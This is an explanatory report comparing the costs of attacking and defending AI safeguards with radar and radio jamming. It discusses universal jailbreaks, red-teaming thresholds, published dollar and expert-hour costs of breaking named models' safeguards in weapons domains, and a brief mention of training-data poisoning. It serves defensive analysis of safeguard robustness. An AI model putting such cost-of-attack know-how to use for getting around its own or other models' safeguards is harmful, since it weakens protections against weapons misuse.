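# Cost asymmetries between attacks and defenses in AI safeguards, compared with electronic warfare

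## AI safeguards, jamming and the terms of the comparison

AI safeguards are technical measures that developers build into AI models, or run alongside them, to prevent misuse. The three relevant here are refusal training, which teaches a model to turn down harmful requests; classifiers, which screen a model's inputs and outputs; and watermarks, which make AI-generated text and images recognizable afterwards. People get around all three, and when developers repair them, people get around the repairs. Nobody has settled whether attackers have a lasting cost advantage. Radar and radio engineers have been engaged in a similar contest, known as electronic warfare, since the 1940s, and its record is long enough to test ideas about which side wins and at what cost.

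### Refusal training, classifiers and watermarks

Refusal training changes the model itself. It can lead a chatbot to decline when a user asks for a text message that will trick his grandmother into giving up her bank password, even though nobody wrote a rule for that case. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training shifts the model toward the kind they rated highly. Developers then add adversarial training, in which they attack their own model and train it to refuse those attacks too. This requires specific examples of failure, and the result, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), is a "cat and mouse" game of new attacks and updates. The learned refusals are stored in the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its answers, so any copy of those parameters includes them.

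A classifier is usually a second model that checks the main model's inputs or outputs, much as a spam filter checks mail. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, started from written lists of what to allow and what to block. Their example for chemical weapons allows explanations of high-school chemistry and the properties of household chemicals, but forbids help with acquiring or purifying restricted ones. A language model wrote sample questions and answers for both lists, and the classifiers were trained on these samples. One classifier checks the question, and another scores the answer after each word fragment and can stop it partway through.

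Some classifiers work from the main model's internal state instead of its text. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained small detectors called linear probes on numbers that the main model already computes as it writes. The team works at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

A watermark lets someone find out later where a text or picture came from, but it doesn't block anything. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), an interim volume of the same international review of AI safety, shows a sentence about parrots with and without a watermark. In the plain version, parrots "mimic" human speech and show "surprising" intelligence; in the watermarked version, they "imitate" it and the intelligence is "amazing". No reader would notice the change, but if the model uses certain words slightly more often throughout a long text, a detector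 that has the pattern can count them and find more than chance would produce. In images the mark is a faint pattern over the pixels, and in audio it is a faint pattern in the sound wave. Bengio and colleagues warn that fairly simple processing can remove or forge such marks.

Developers often stack safeguards, for instance by putting a model with refusal training between an input classifier and an output classifier. An attack then has to get past each of them.

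### Jailbreaks, hosted models and open weights

A jailbreak is a way of writing a request so that the model gives an answer its safeguards should have blocked. It may work on one question and fail on the next. A universal jailbreak is a reusable method that gets a model to answer most harmful requests in a domain, such as chemical weapons.

Sharma and colleagues concentrate on universal jailbreaks because these could help a novice make such a weapon. Someone without scientific training has many steps to get through, cannot check whether an answer is right, and gains little from generalities. To bring that person close to expert level, a method would have to reliably draw out detailed answers on nearly every step. A universal jailbreak does this, in effect removing the model's safeguards.

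The threshold for "most" differs between studies. Sharma and colleagues gave their red-teamers, people whom a developer authorizes to attack a safeguard and report its weaknesses, ten forbidden questions, and looked for a method that answered all ten in at least half the detail of an unguarded model. Cunningham and colleagues used eight questions. Their formal definition of a universal jailbreak requires answers to only a majority of the questions, but they counted a jailbreak as universal only if it answered all eight, and classified anything that answered more than five as a "high-risk vulnerability". An attack that answers six of the eight therefore meets their definition but is not counted as universal, so a statement that nobody found a universal jailbreak means little unless the reader knows which threshold was used.

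A developer can do more about jailbreaks when it runs the model itself. A hosted model stays on its developer's servers, and users reach it through an app or a programming interface. The developer can therefore screen traffic with classifiers, find and close suspicious accounts, and fix a weakness for every user at once. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run it on their own machine. It then runs without a classifier unless the user installs one, and a user with some skill can retrain the model to stop refusing requests.

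The developer also can't recall an open-weight model. Hosting sites can delete their copies, which stops casual users, but determined users will find copies elsewhere, and nobody has to install the developer's updates. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones, so this difference between open and closed models affects capable systems.

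The line between the two is not always sharp, because some developers let customers retrain a hosted model through the programming interface without releasing its parameters.

### Radar, radio links and how they fail

Electronic warfare makes a good comparison because its attacks and defenses have evolved together over a long period. Ross Anderson, in the chapter *Electronic and Information Warfare* of his textbook *Security Engineering* (2020), calls it the first area of electronic security where this happened with capable and motivated people on both sides.

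A radar transmits a short radio pulse and picks up the echo. The delay gives the distance, since radio waves travel at the speed of light. An echo from an aircraft 150 kilometers away arrives about a thousandth of a second after the pulse is sent. The direction of the antenna gives the bearing. If the aircraft is moving toward or away from the radar, the echo returns at a slightly different frequency, for the same reason that a siren changes pitch as it passes. This Doppler shift gives the speed at which the aircraft is approaching or receding. Hills, waves and rain also send back echoes, called clutter, and the receiver has to separate the aircraft's echo from these.

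A radio link is simpler because the signal travels only once, from a transmitter to a separate receiver. Here too, the receiver has to pick out a weak signal from background noise.

Jamming tries to make that impossible. Naval Gazing's *Electronic Warfare Part 2*, an explainer on a naval blog, likens the crudest kind to talking while someone plays loud music. The jammer fills the relevant frequencies with noise, which drowns out the wanted signal. Jamming can also work without a transmitter. Thin strips of foil, cut to half the radar's wavelength and thrown from an aircraft, reflect the pulses so well that a cloud of them hides what is behind or inside it.

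In deception jamming, the jammer picks up the radar's pulse and sends back a copy, slightly late or at a slightly altered frequency, so the radar shows an aircraft at the wrong distance or speed. If the deception is good, the operator sees a clear picture and believes it, whereas with noise he would at least know that he could not see.

All of these techniques can be countered. Foil is so light that it loses its speed almost at once, so a radar that measures speed can discard whatever is hardly moving. Naval Gazing's *Electronic Warfare Part 3* (2018) describes a wartime German version that screened out echoes moving at less than 13 miles an hour relative to the radar. It also screened out any bomber flying straight across the line of sight, and a strong wind could move the foil fast enough to make it reappear on the screen. In electronic warfare terms, the radar is the measure, the foil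 is the countermeasure, and the speed filter is the counter-countermeasure.

Anderson describes one escalation that starts with a jammer that anticipates the radar's pulses and sends false echoes to match. The radar then varies its timing at random, so the jammer has to wait for each pulse before it can reply, and its false aircraft can only appear farther away than the real one. The radar responds by tracking only the first echo to return, and the jammer turns up its power until it swamps the receiver's automatic volume control. By this stage Anderson uses the term "(counter)4-measures". This report calls any step that makes a sensor, link or safeguard fail a countermeasure, and any change that restores it a counter-countermeasure, at any stage of the escalation.

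AI safeguards have begun to escalate in the same way as electronic warfare. The classifiers of Sharma and colleagues judged questions and answers separately. Further testing found attacks that exploited this separation, and Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two classifiers with one that judges each answer together with its question.

### Who stands where

A safeguard, like a radar receiver, has to pick out a few signals that matter from many that do not. When Cunningham and colleagues ran their final system silently on real traffic, it flagged 0.05 percent of it. Some of that flagged traffic may have been harmless, and blocking it would have been a false refusal. The figure also excludes any harmful traffic the system missed. Radar operators face the same two kinds of error, false alarms and missed targets.

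| | Radar | Radio link | Refusal training or classifier | Watermark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it must pick out | Echo from an aircraft | The message | Harmful request or answer | The hidden mark |
| What surrounds it | Clutter | Noise and other stations | Ordinary use | Unmarked text and images |
| Defender | Whoever operates the radar | Whoever uses the link | Developer | Developer, or whoever runs the detector |
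| Attacker | Whoever jams or deceives it | Whoever jams it | Jailbreaker | Whoever removes or forges the mark |

A jailbreaker is comparable to a jammer, though more closely to one that uses deception than one that uses noise. The jailbreaker disguises a request that the classifier should catch, and rarely has any reason to flood the classifier with junk. This is like a bomber carrying its own jammer, because the jailbreaker is both the thing to detect and the source of the interference. The comparison with radio jamming is weaker, since someone who jams a radio link is interfering with communication between other people, and a jailbreak involves no such third party. For watermarks, forging a mark is much like planting a false radar echo, while removing one is closer to making the aircraft itself hard to detect.

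Combining safeguards also has a parallel in electronic warfare. Anderson points out that combining two alarm systems generally improves either the rate of false alarms or the rate of missed alarms and makes the other worse. If fighters scramble when either the radar or the infrared sensor detects something, they will often fly for nothing, but if they scramble only when both do, the enemy has to fool just one sensor. A developer with two classifiers must similarly choose between blocking more harmless requests and letting more harmful ones through.

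Captured equipment is the nearest military parallel to open-weight models. Designers of military radios assume that the enemy will eventually capture a radio and the keys inside it, and they try to prevent that one loss from exposing the whole network. The developer of an open-weight model gives everyone, including attackers, the complete model on the day of release.

In this report, the attacker is whoever works against the sensor, the link or the safeguard, and the defender is whoever keeps it working. In war, "attacker" usually means the side on the offensive. A bomber that drops foil to blind a radar is an attacker in both senses. But an army under bombardment can also be the attacker in this report's sense, if it jams the small radio sensors in the shells' noses that set them off just above the ground. The gunners firing the shells are then the defenders.

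Military usage does not apply "attack" and "defense" consistently. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2022) classifies radar jamming as "electronic attack" but also says it can protect the forces that use it. Anderson, writing about aircraft that jam radar to protect themselves, calls the radar operators the attackers. In work on AI safeguards, "attacker" implies no blame, and a red-teamer employed by the developer is an attacker during the test.

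### Two questions

With the roles fixed, the comparison can address two questions. One is whether attack is cheaper than defense for reasons that would survive the other side's best reply. Bengio and colleagues write that "some evidence" suggests circumvention is getting cheaper relative to building and maintaining safeguards. Their leading example is that as few as 250 malicious documents in a model's training data can plant a hidden fault. However, this example concerns tampering with a model before release, and they give no measured cost of defense for comparison.

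The same authors also report an opposite trend. Developers' own figures show that prompt injection, which uses specially written inputs to get around a model's safeguards, has slowly become less successful, although attackers with ten tries still succeeded about half the time. Neither trend can show whether an advantage is permanent. Foil could blind radar in wartime, yet every air force still depends on radar eighty years later.

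The other question is which defenses have lasted. Some repairs in electronic warfare worked only until the other side found a way around them, but others have stayed in use for decades. One of these is frequency hopping, in which the transmitter and receiver switch frequencies together in a sequence the jammer does not know. Its inventors proposed it in the 1940s to protect radio-controlled torpedoes, and Bluetooth headsets now use it. If the lasting defenses share a property that the short-lived ones lack, the makers of AI safeguards would want to know whether their safeguards can have it too.

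## What a cost asymmetry is and how it is measured

Whether attack is cheaper than defense depends on which costs go into the comparison. What the two sides have spent so far is a poor guide, since that money is gone whatever they do next. It makes more sense to look at the next step, in which the defender pays for an improvement and the attacker pays to undo it. The cost-exchange ratio compares those two bills:

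*cost-exchange ratio = attacker's cost of undoing an improvement ÷ defender's cost of making it*

Above 1, the ratio favors the defender, because getting back in costs more than the improvement did. Below 1, it favors the attacker.

### Nitze's test for missile defense

This comparison was central to an argument about nuclear missiles in the 1980s. In March 1983 President Reagan described a future in which nations would rely on defenses against attack instead of the threat of retaliation. The White House's *Presenting the Strategic Defense Initiative* (1985) describes the Strategic Defense Initiative, or SDI, as the research program that would find out whether technology could make this possible. Critics objected that the Soviet Union could respond with more missiles and decoys, which would cost less than the defenses.

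Paul Nitze, who advised Reagan and Secretary of State George Shultz on arms control, turned this objection into a test. He presented it in a speech at the World Affairs Council in Philadelphia on February 20, 1985, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. Arms Control Wonk (2010), a blog on nuclear policy, lists his three conditions: missile defenses had to be feasible, survivable and "cost-effective at the margin". The last condition means that adding to the defense must cost less than offsetting the addition. Otherwise, every new interceptor gives the other side a reason to build more missiles. The ratio must therefore be above 1 for the next increment of defense.

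Nitze had political reasons for setting a demanding test. Arms Control Wonk says that he and Shultz needed such criteria to secure deep cuts in nuclear forces. *The Strategic Concept*, a chapter of the Nitze biography *America's Cold Warrior*, says that some officials suspected him of wanting to trade SDI away for an agreement. The administration still adopted his wording, promising in talking points from the period, held by the Reagan Library (2024), to judge defenses desirable "only if they are survivable and cost-effective at the margin".

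Nitze's test compares costs at the margin, which can give a different result from comparing total costs. The Heritage Foundation's *In the Key Battle of Comparative Costs, Strategic Defense Is a Winner*, a paper in favor of SDI, quotes a Soviet claim that effective countermeasures would cost 1 to 2 percent as much as the defense. That figure compares two complete systems. A defense might need enormous spending on sensors before it can stop a single missile, after which each extra interceptor is fairly cheap. Such a defense could compare very badly on total cost and still pass Nitze's test for every later addition.

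The Heritage Foundation argued that countermeasures would cost the Soviets more than critics alleged, and that the cost ratio was therefore no longer a good reason to oppose the program. Neither side had a working system to price, so these were forecasts. The paper also notes that costs change as technology and doctrine change, which is true of any such ratio. AI safeguards are easier to study in one respect, because both the safeguards and the attacks exist and people can test them against each other.

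### Four costs and a worked example

Attackers and defenders both have one-time and recurring costs. The attacker has the initial cost of finding an attack and a small cost each time he uses it. The defender has a fixed cost for building or repairing the safeguard and, on a hosted model, often a running cost for each request, such as the extra computing a classifier needs.

*attacker's total = cost of finding + (number of uses × cost per use)*

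*defender's total = fixed cost + (number of requests × cost per request)*

The attacker pays only for his own requests, while the developer has to pay to screen everybody's. The system that Cunningham and colleagues ran on real traffic flagged about one in every 2,000 exchanges it examined. False refusals also hurt the developer, though they don't add to its computing bill. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that scores models on both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

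The cost of finding an attack is the hardest cost to assign, because attackers can share what they find. Once someone posts a working jailbreak on a forum, the next user can find it with almost no effort. The defender has a similar advantage on a hosted model, where one fix protects every user.

The cost asymmetry depends heavily on which attacks a patch stops. In an invented example, an attacker spends $300 to find a jailbreak and the developer spends $20,000 on a patch. If the patch stops only that jailbreak, the attacker finds a similar one for another $300. If it stops the whole class of attacks the jailbreak belonged to, finding a new one costs $14,000.

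| Invented figures | Patch stops one attack | Patch closes the class |
|---|---|---|
| Defender pays for the patch | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Attacker pays for the next attack | $300 | $14,000 |
| Cost-exchange ratio | 0.015 | 0.7 |
| Attacker's total after ten such rounds | $3,000 | $140,000 |
| Defender's total after ten such rounds | $200,000 | $200,000 |

The patch costs the same in both versions, but the ratio is almost 47 times better when the patch blocks the whole class of attacks. Even then, the ratio is below 1, so the patch would fail Nitze's test.

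A cost-exchange ratio means little without the number of attackers, whether they share methods, and the period it covers. Suppose, in the same example, that fifty groups want to break the model and do not share their methods. After the better patch they must spend a total of $700,000, and the ratio rises to 35. If one of them publishes a working attack, the ratio falls back to 0.7. Now suppose instead that the better patch adds a hundredth of a cent to the cost of every request, on a service with 100 million requests a month. That adds $10,000 a month, so after a year the defender has spent $140,000 on the patch, and the ratio for a single attacker has dropped from 0.7 to 0.1.

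### Success rates, work factors and deep pockets

Most published tests of safeguards report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that get through. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which publishes one company's safety tests of AI models, reports these rates for models released in November 2026. A single attempt to get help with chemical weapons had a 1.4 percent chance of succeeding against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7 percent chance against Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. For biological weapons, the rates were 2.9 and 6.2 percent.

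If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 71 tries on average to break the OpenAI model on chemistry and about 18 to break the Google one. At a few cents a try, both are cheap. But if the developer closes an account after ten suspicious requests, and each new account takes the attacker money and an afternoon, 71 tries is a real obstacle, even though the success rate is the same. These rates also cannot be used to calculate the price of a universal jailbreak, because a single break is not a universal jailbreak.

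Averages also hide differences in skill. In one tally from Gray Swan's public red-teaming competitions, 2.8 percent of 5.7 million messages produced a break, but only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants got any. For the other three-quarters, a successful attack would have taken more effort than they were willing or able to put in.

A work factor is the effort an attacker must spend to break a defense, measured in money, hours or computation. It is only the numerator of the cost-exchange ratio, which divides the attacker's cost by the defender's. A work factor of $14,000 would be a good return for a defender who spent $1,000 on the defense, but a poor one for a defender who spent $1 million. A developer can therefore raise the work factor every year and still have a cost-exchange ratio far below 1.

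The cost ratio is separate from the two sides' budgets, and a rich defender can afford a bad ratio. At 0.015, the defender has to spend about $67 for every dollar the attacker spends. A large AI company can easily do that against a hobbyist, but might not be able to against a government's intelligence service. In general, the defender can keep up as long as its budget divided by the attacker's is larger than 1 divided by the ratio.

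How much each side will spend also depends on what it stands to gain or lose. A developer may pay $20,000 to stop a $300 attack if the attack could help someone make a nerve agent, while an attacker who only wants to show off may give up after a weekend. So a safeguard can hold for years even when defense is expensive, because its owner may be willing to spend more than its attackers.

### FAR.AI's price of a jailbreak

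*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, is the closest thing to a price list for jailbreaks. It compares four hosted models: Grok 4.5 from SpaceXAI, Gemini 3.1 Pro from Google DeepMind, Claude Fable 5 from Anthropic and GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenAI. The tests ran in the weeks starting June 29 and July 13, 2026.

The team collected 67 techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, and combined them into 1,500 candidate attacks. A program picked 1,000 of these at random from more than 100 million possible combinations, and one experienced red-teamer built the other 500. The requests covered five domains, with 72 requests in each: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half were technical questions whose answers would themselves be harmful, and half stated a plainly harmful aim.

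A candidate counted as a universal jailbreak in a domain if it succeeded on at least 75 percent of that domain's requests. To save money, the team first tried every candidate on eight requests per domain. Candidates that succeeded on at least half moved on to 24 more, and only those that passed that round went on to all 72. Automated graders judged whether each attack succeeded. When checked against human judgments of 600 responses, the graders had marked 2.3 percent of failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6 percent of successful ones, so the counts are more likely too low than too high.

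Random search found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The red-teamer's smaller set produced 385 for Grok and 231 for Gemini. Neither produced any for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

To turn such results into dollars, Timm and colleagues imagine an attacker on a budget who works through the random candidates one at a time. He tries each on eight requests and drops it if fewer than half succeed. He tests the survivors on about a hundred requests and stops at the first that clears the 75 percent threshold. His expected bill is roughly:

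*price per attempt × candidates tried before success × attempts per candidate*

The full formula is only a little longer:

*cost = c × [8 + s × (103 − 8)] × (V ÷ W) × r*

Here *c* is the average price of one attempt, based on the developer's published rates, and *s* is the average chance that a candidate survives the eight-request screen. The full test takes 103 requests, the fewest needed to reliably distinguish an attack that works 85 percent of the time from one that works 75 percent of the time. *V* is the number of candidates in the pool, and *W* is the number expected to pass both the screen and the full test. *r* corrects for near-duplicates. Ten small variations on one trick count as one weakness, because an attacker searching at random is less likely to find it than to find any one of ten different weaknesses.

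In an invented example, an attempt costs five cents, the chance of surviving the screen is 10 percent, and a pool of 1,000 has 20 expected successes. The attacker makes an average of 17.5 attempts per candidate and goes through 50 candidates. Multiplying by 1.5 to correct for duplicates raises this to 75 candidates, for a total cost of about $66.

Timm and colleagues' actual estimates were:

| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
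|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | over $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | over $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

The entries marked "over $14,200" are lower bounds, for cases in which no candidate passed. A search that finds no successes still limits how common they can be. If a share *p* of all possible candidates worked, the chance that *n* random ones would all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance falls below 5 percent once *p* is more than about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 1,000 failures, one can be 95 percent confident that no more than about 3 candidates in 1,000 work, so an attacker should expect to try at least 333 before finding one. The team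 priced that search at $14,200.

The true cost could be far higher, or there may be no universal jailbreak of this kind. The bound is also on the average cost, so a lucky attacker could pay much less. It is $14,200 in every case where the search found nothing, which suggests that it depends more on how hard FAR.AI searched than on how strong each safeguard is. It can't be used to tell whether Claude Fable 5 is better defended than GPT-5.6 Sol, or whether either is better defended on biology than Grok 4.5.

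### How far to trust the dollar figures

The ranking of the models by cost to break is more reliable than the dollar amounts. An attacker who skips the eight-request screen and gives every candidate the full test would pay $719 instead of $102 for Grok 4.5 on chemistry, and $3,300 instead of $307 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Timm and colleagues varied this and other settings, and in every case Grok was the cheapest to break, followed by Gemini.

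*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's launch announcement of July 29, gives lower figures of $58 for Grok 4.5 overall and $24 for its cyber domain. These appear to be simple averages, total spending divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found, with near-duplicates counted separately. Grok's weakest domain is cyber by this average but chemistry by the more careful estimate. The announcement also says that $58 was enough for an attack that worked across every domain tested. The technical report contradicts this, since it records no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology.

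More importantly, the formula includes only the developer's charges for using the model, and assumes the attacker already has FAR.AI's toolkit. Someone starting from nothing would have to build or borrow one, and Timm and colleagues say that for such a person the figures are a relative comparison, not an absolute price. The formula also omits wages and the cost of accounts that the developer shuts down along the way.

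Other omissions make attacks look more expensive than they are. The prices are for random search, but about three-quarters of the red-teamer's 500 candidates were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, compared with 6 percent of the random ones. An attacker with that skill would spend much less, though his time also has a cost. The team also left out adaptive attacks, which adjust to the model's responses. Adam Gleave of FAR.AI says in *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that the test was deliberately not the hardest possible. Timm and colleagues note that adaptive attacks can work well against the most robust models but cost substantially more to run.

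The price of getting an answer does not measure how useful the answer is. The graders checked that responses were specific and on topic, but not that they were correct. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports on a proposal by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, that addresses part of this gap. It would rate the severity of jailbreaks much as security teams rate software flaws, by how much capability they unlock, how widely they apply and how easy they are to use. A $100 jailbreak that produces vague chemistry would then rank as less severe than a $5,000 one that produces a working procedure.

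OpenAI and Google have since released newer models, including the two in Gray Swan's November figures. Those figures are success rates, so they can't be added to the list of prices.

### Expert hours at the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, measures the attacker's effort in working time. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies compared the institute's results for two models released six months apart. His team needed about 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for the earlier model and more than seven hours for the later one. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes this as a 40-fold difference in expert effort for certain kinds of malicious request. Its testers still found vulnerabilities in every system they examined.

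This is consistent with FAR.AI's failure to break two models. The Institute's report covers models released up to October 2025, and its experts spend much of their time looking for new attacks, whereas FAR.AI tried a fixed list of combinations of known techniques. A safeguard can withstand everything on that list and still be broken by a specialist who has a day to work on it.

The 40-fold figure probably mixes two of the costs described earlier, finding an attack and using it. Davies says the 10-minute attack was already public, so the 10 minutes mostly cover using it. The seven hours presumably also include finding one. The later model was clearly harder to break, but part of the difference may be that nobody had yet published an attack that worked on it.

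Hours account for the skilled labor that FAR.AI's formula omits, but Davies calls them "a pretty rough metric". A team with two years' practice and its own tools can do more in an hour than a novice can. Davies also says his side develops more sophisticated attacks whenever defenders make progress, so seven hours of work today may produce a stronger attack than seven hours did a year earlier. Hours also leave out computing costs, which is one reason some researchers measure attacks in computation instead.

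At a hypothetical rate of $150 an hour, the two times come to $25 and a little over $1,000. These figures aren't comparable with FAR.AI's prices, because the Institute's cover only labor and FAR.AI's cover only machine charges.

### What makes a safeguard expensive to break

Davies tested whether smarter models are harder to fool, which would strengthen safeguards at no extra cost to the defender. Using data from a competition that the Institute ran with Gray Swan, Davies compared each model's resistance to attack with its score on a benchmark of difficult science questions. More capable models did slightly better, but capability scores accounted for less than 10 percent of the variation in robustness (R squared = 0.097).

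Davies concludes that robustness comes mainly from effort and investment, such as adding classifiers or training specifically against attacks. The weak correlation between capability and robustness does not establish this alone, since it shows only that capability explains little, and he calls the benchmark flawed. Comparing domains within one model gives better evidence. Breaking one model's safeguards took about five hours for biological misuse requests, which its developer had worked to block, but about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. The model was equally capable in both tests, but its developer had put different amounts of work into protecting each domain.

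FAR.AI's results fit this. The red-teamer's candidates included 10 universal jailbreaks in biology for Grok 4.3 and none for its successor, Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 was about as exposed as Grok 4.3 or more so. If the model had simply become more perceptive, it would probably have improved in more than one domain. Providers differ as well. Davies gives about 30 minutes for one company's latest model and about five hours for another's. According to the summary of his talk, open-weight models are 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

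If developers must pay for robustness, the cost-exchange ratio depends on how much they pay, and neither FAR.AI nor the Institute gives a figure. Timm and colleagues say only that the strongest safeguards they tested appear to result from more than a year of work on layered defenses. Suppose, as another invented figure, that a developer spent $1 million on that work. If a single attacker must pay at least $14,200, the ratio is at least 0.014, about as bad as the worse patch in the example above. But $14,200 is only a lower bound, so the true ratio could be well above 1. Later developers may also pay less than the first ones. Timm and colleagues say that the defenses they recommend are already public and in use at other companies, and that the weaker models could meet their minimum standard by adopting them.

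## Structural advantage and the physics of jamming

FAR.AI estimated that it cost $102 to break Grok 4.5 on chemistry in July 2026, but Grok's developer could apparently raise that price with better defenses. The estimate therefore doesn't establish a structural asymmetry, which is a cost advantage that remains after both sides have made their best available response. Radar jamming has a structural asymmetry that follows from geometry, so its size can be calculated.

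### Advantages that do not last

A temporary lead can look structural. In the early 1950s, engineers began building jammers around the carcinotron, a vacuum tube whose frequency changed with the voltage across it. A single tube could sweep through the frequencies of many radars so fast that all of them showed constant noise, and some people thought ground radar might become obsolete. By the 1960s, radars with more power, narrower beams and a frequency that changed from pulse to pulse could again detect targets through the noise.

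The advantage from surprise fades even sooner, sometimes without any new equipment. The Federation of American Scientists' *Countermeasures*, a chapter of a US naval weapons textbook, describes a deception jammer that gradually increases the delay of its false echo. The radar's automatic tracker follows the stronger false echo away from the aircraft. An operator who knows the trick can see the two echoes separate on his screen and switch to manual tracking. Manual tracking is less smooth, so the guns still miss by more than they would have without the jammer, and that part of the jammer's advantage does not depend on surprise.

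Attacks are also easier when defenders neglect protection. In the foreword to a postwar catalog, the US Naval Research Laboratory admitted that radar designers in World War II often sacrificed protection against jamming to meet other military needs and speed up development. That may have been sensible in wartime, but it is part of the reason those radars were easy to jam.

The outcome of a battle rarely shows which of these was at work. According to the same naval textbook, Egyptian jamming in the 1973 war completely disrupted the radio link between Israeli aircraft and troops on the ground. We could call that a structural advantage only if we knew what radios Israel could have had and how Egypt could have countered them.

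An advantage is therefore structural if one side would still pay less for the same result after attacker and defender had adapted to each other, using current technology, until neither could do better by changing. Glaser and Kaufmann's *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* uses a similar ratio for land warfare: the cost of the forces an invader needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. This ratio shows a structural advantage only if both sides have chosen their forces well.

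Most claims of structural advantage are provisional because, in practice, nobody can list every possible response. Claims based on a law of physics are more secure because the law also applies to equipment that nobody has built yet.

### The jamming equation

Suppose an aircraft carries a jammer to hide itself from a radar, and the jammer's signal fits exactly within the band of frequencies that the radar receives. The outcome depends on six quantities:

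- *R* is the distance between the radar and the aircraft.
- *Pr* is the power the radar transmits during a pulse.
- *Gr* is the gain of the radar's antenna, meaning how many times stronger its signal is along the beam than if the same power spread evenly in all directions.
- *σ* is the aircraft's radar cross section, the area that would account for its echo if it caught all the power falling on that area and scattered it evenly.
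- *Pj* is the power the jammer transmits.
- *Gj* is the gain of the jammer's antenna toward the radar.

At distance *R*, a signal has spread over a sphere with an area of 4π*R*². The radar's pulse therefore reaches the aircraft with this much power per square meter:

*Pr Gr ÷ 4πR²*

The aircraft sends back that amount multiplied by *σ*. The echo then spreads over another sphere of the same size on its way home, so its strength at the radar is:

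*S = Pr Gr σ ÷ (4πR²)²*

The jammer's signal makes only the return trip:

*J = Pj Gj ÷ 4πR²*

Both signals arrive from the same direction and enter the same antenna, so the antenna's sensitivity cancels when one is divided by the other. What is left is the jamming-to-signal ratio, which the U.S. Air Force Academy's *Demo — Jammer / J/S Explorer* plots for its students:

*J/S = 4πR² (Pj Gj) ÷ (Pr Gr σ)*

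When the distance doubles, the echo falls to a sixteenth of its strength and the jamming only to a quarter, so the ratio rises fourfold. When the aircraft closes in, the ratio falls again, and at some point the echo is strong enough to see. This is the burn-through range. If the radar can detect the aircraft as soon as the echo equals the jamming, *J/S* is 1 there, and solving for the distance gives:

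*burn-through range = √[Pr Gr σ ÷ (4π Pj Gj)]*

Suppose, for example, that a 100-kilowatt radar with an antenna gain of 1,000 illuminates an aircraft with a cross section of 10 square meters. The aircraft's jammer radiates 100 watts equally in all directions, so its gain is 1. The top of the fraction is 100,000 × 1,000 × 10, or one billion, and the bottom is about 1,257. The square root of the result gives a burn-through range of about 892 meters. An aircraft flying at 250 meters per second would cover that distance in less than four seconds.

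### Why a hundred watts is enough

The radar has a thousand times the jammer's power, and its antenna concentrates that power a thousandfold, but very little of it hits the aircraft. At 10 kilometers, the pulse delivers about 0.08 watts per square meter, so an aircraft with a radar cross section of 10 square meters reflects about 0.8 watts. The radar has to detect that echo against the 100 watts of noise that the jammer transmits from the same aircraft.

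| Distance | Power the aircraft reflects | Power the jammer transmits | *J/S* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 km | 318 W | 100 W | 0.3 |
| 0.9 km | about 100 W | 100 W | about 1 |
| 10 km | 0.8 W | 100 W | 126 |
| 50 km | 0.03 W | 100 W | 3,142 |

To see this aircraft at 50 kilometers by power alone, the radar would have to transmit pulses of 314 megawatts.

The jammer's advantage passes the test for power. However much power the radar transmits, a given jammer can overcome it beyond some distance, and the power the jammer needs falls to a quarter each time the distance doubles. But by the same equation, any radar can overcome any jammer at close enough range. Adding power on either side changes only the distance at which the advantage switches.

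To double the burn-through range, the defender must quadruple the radar's power to 400 kilowatts, and the attacker can undo this by quadrupling the jammer's power to 400 watts. The attacker adds 300 watts and the defender adds 300,000, so the cost-exchange ratio in peak power is 0.001. Comparing peak power overstates the defender's disadvantage, because the radar transmits only in pulses, whereas the jammer has to transmit continuously. If the radar sends a thousand pulses a second, each a millionth of a second long, it is on for a thousandth of the time. Its average power then rises from 100 watts to 400, the same as the jammer's, so the ratio in average power is 1.

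Neither figure is a cost in money, and a watt is harder to supply on an aircraft than on the ground. According to the Federation of American Scientists chapter, a noise jammer's large average power requires a large, heavy transmitter and power supply, which take up space that could hold fuel or weapons. The chapter concludes that a ground or ship radar has the advantage over an airborne jammer in a contest of power alone. This is consistent with the equation, which gives the power each side needs but not how hard that power is to supply.

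The burn-through range of 892 meters is also only a rough estimate. The U.S. Air Force Academy's *Reading — Electromagnetic Attack* says that a modern radar that measures speed can still track an aircraft when the jamming is about ten times stronger than the echo, which would extend burn-through in the example to 2.8 kilometers. An aircraft's cross section can also vary by a factor of 1,000 depending on the radar's viewing angle, which changes the burn-through range by a factor of about 32. Stealth helps the jammer by reducing the cross section. Cutting it from 10 square meters to 1 shrinks burn-through under the original assumption to less than 300 meters.

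### Spot and barrage jamming

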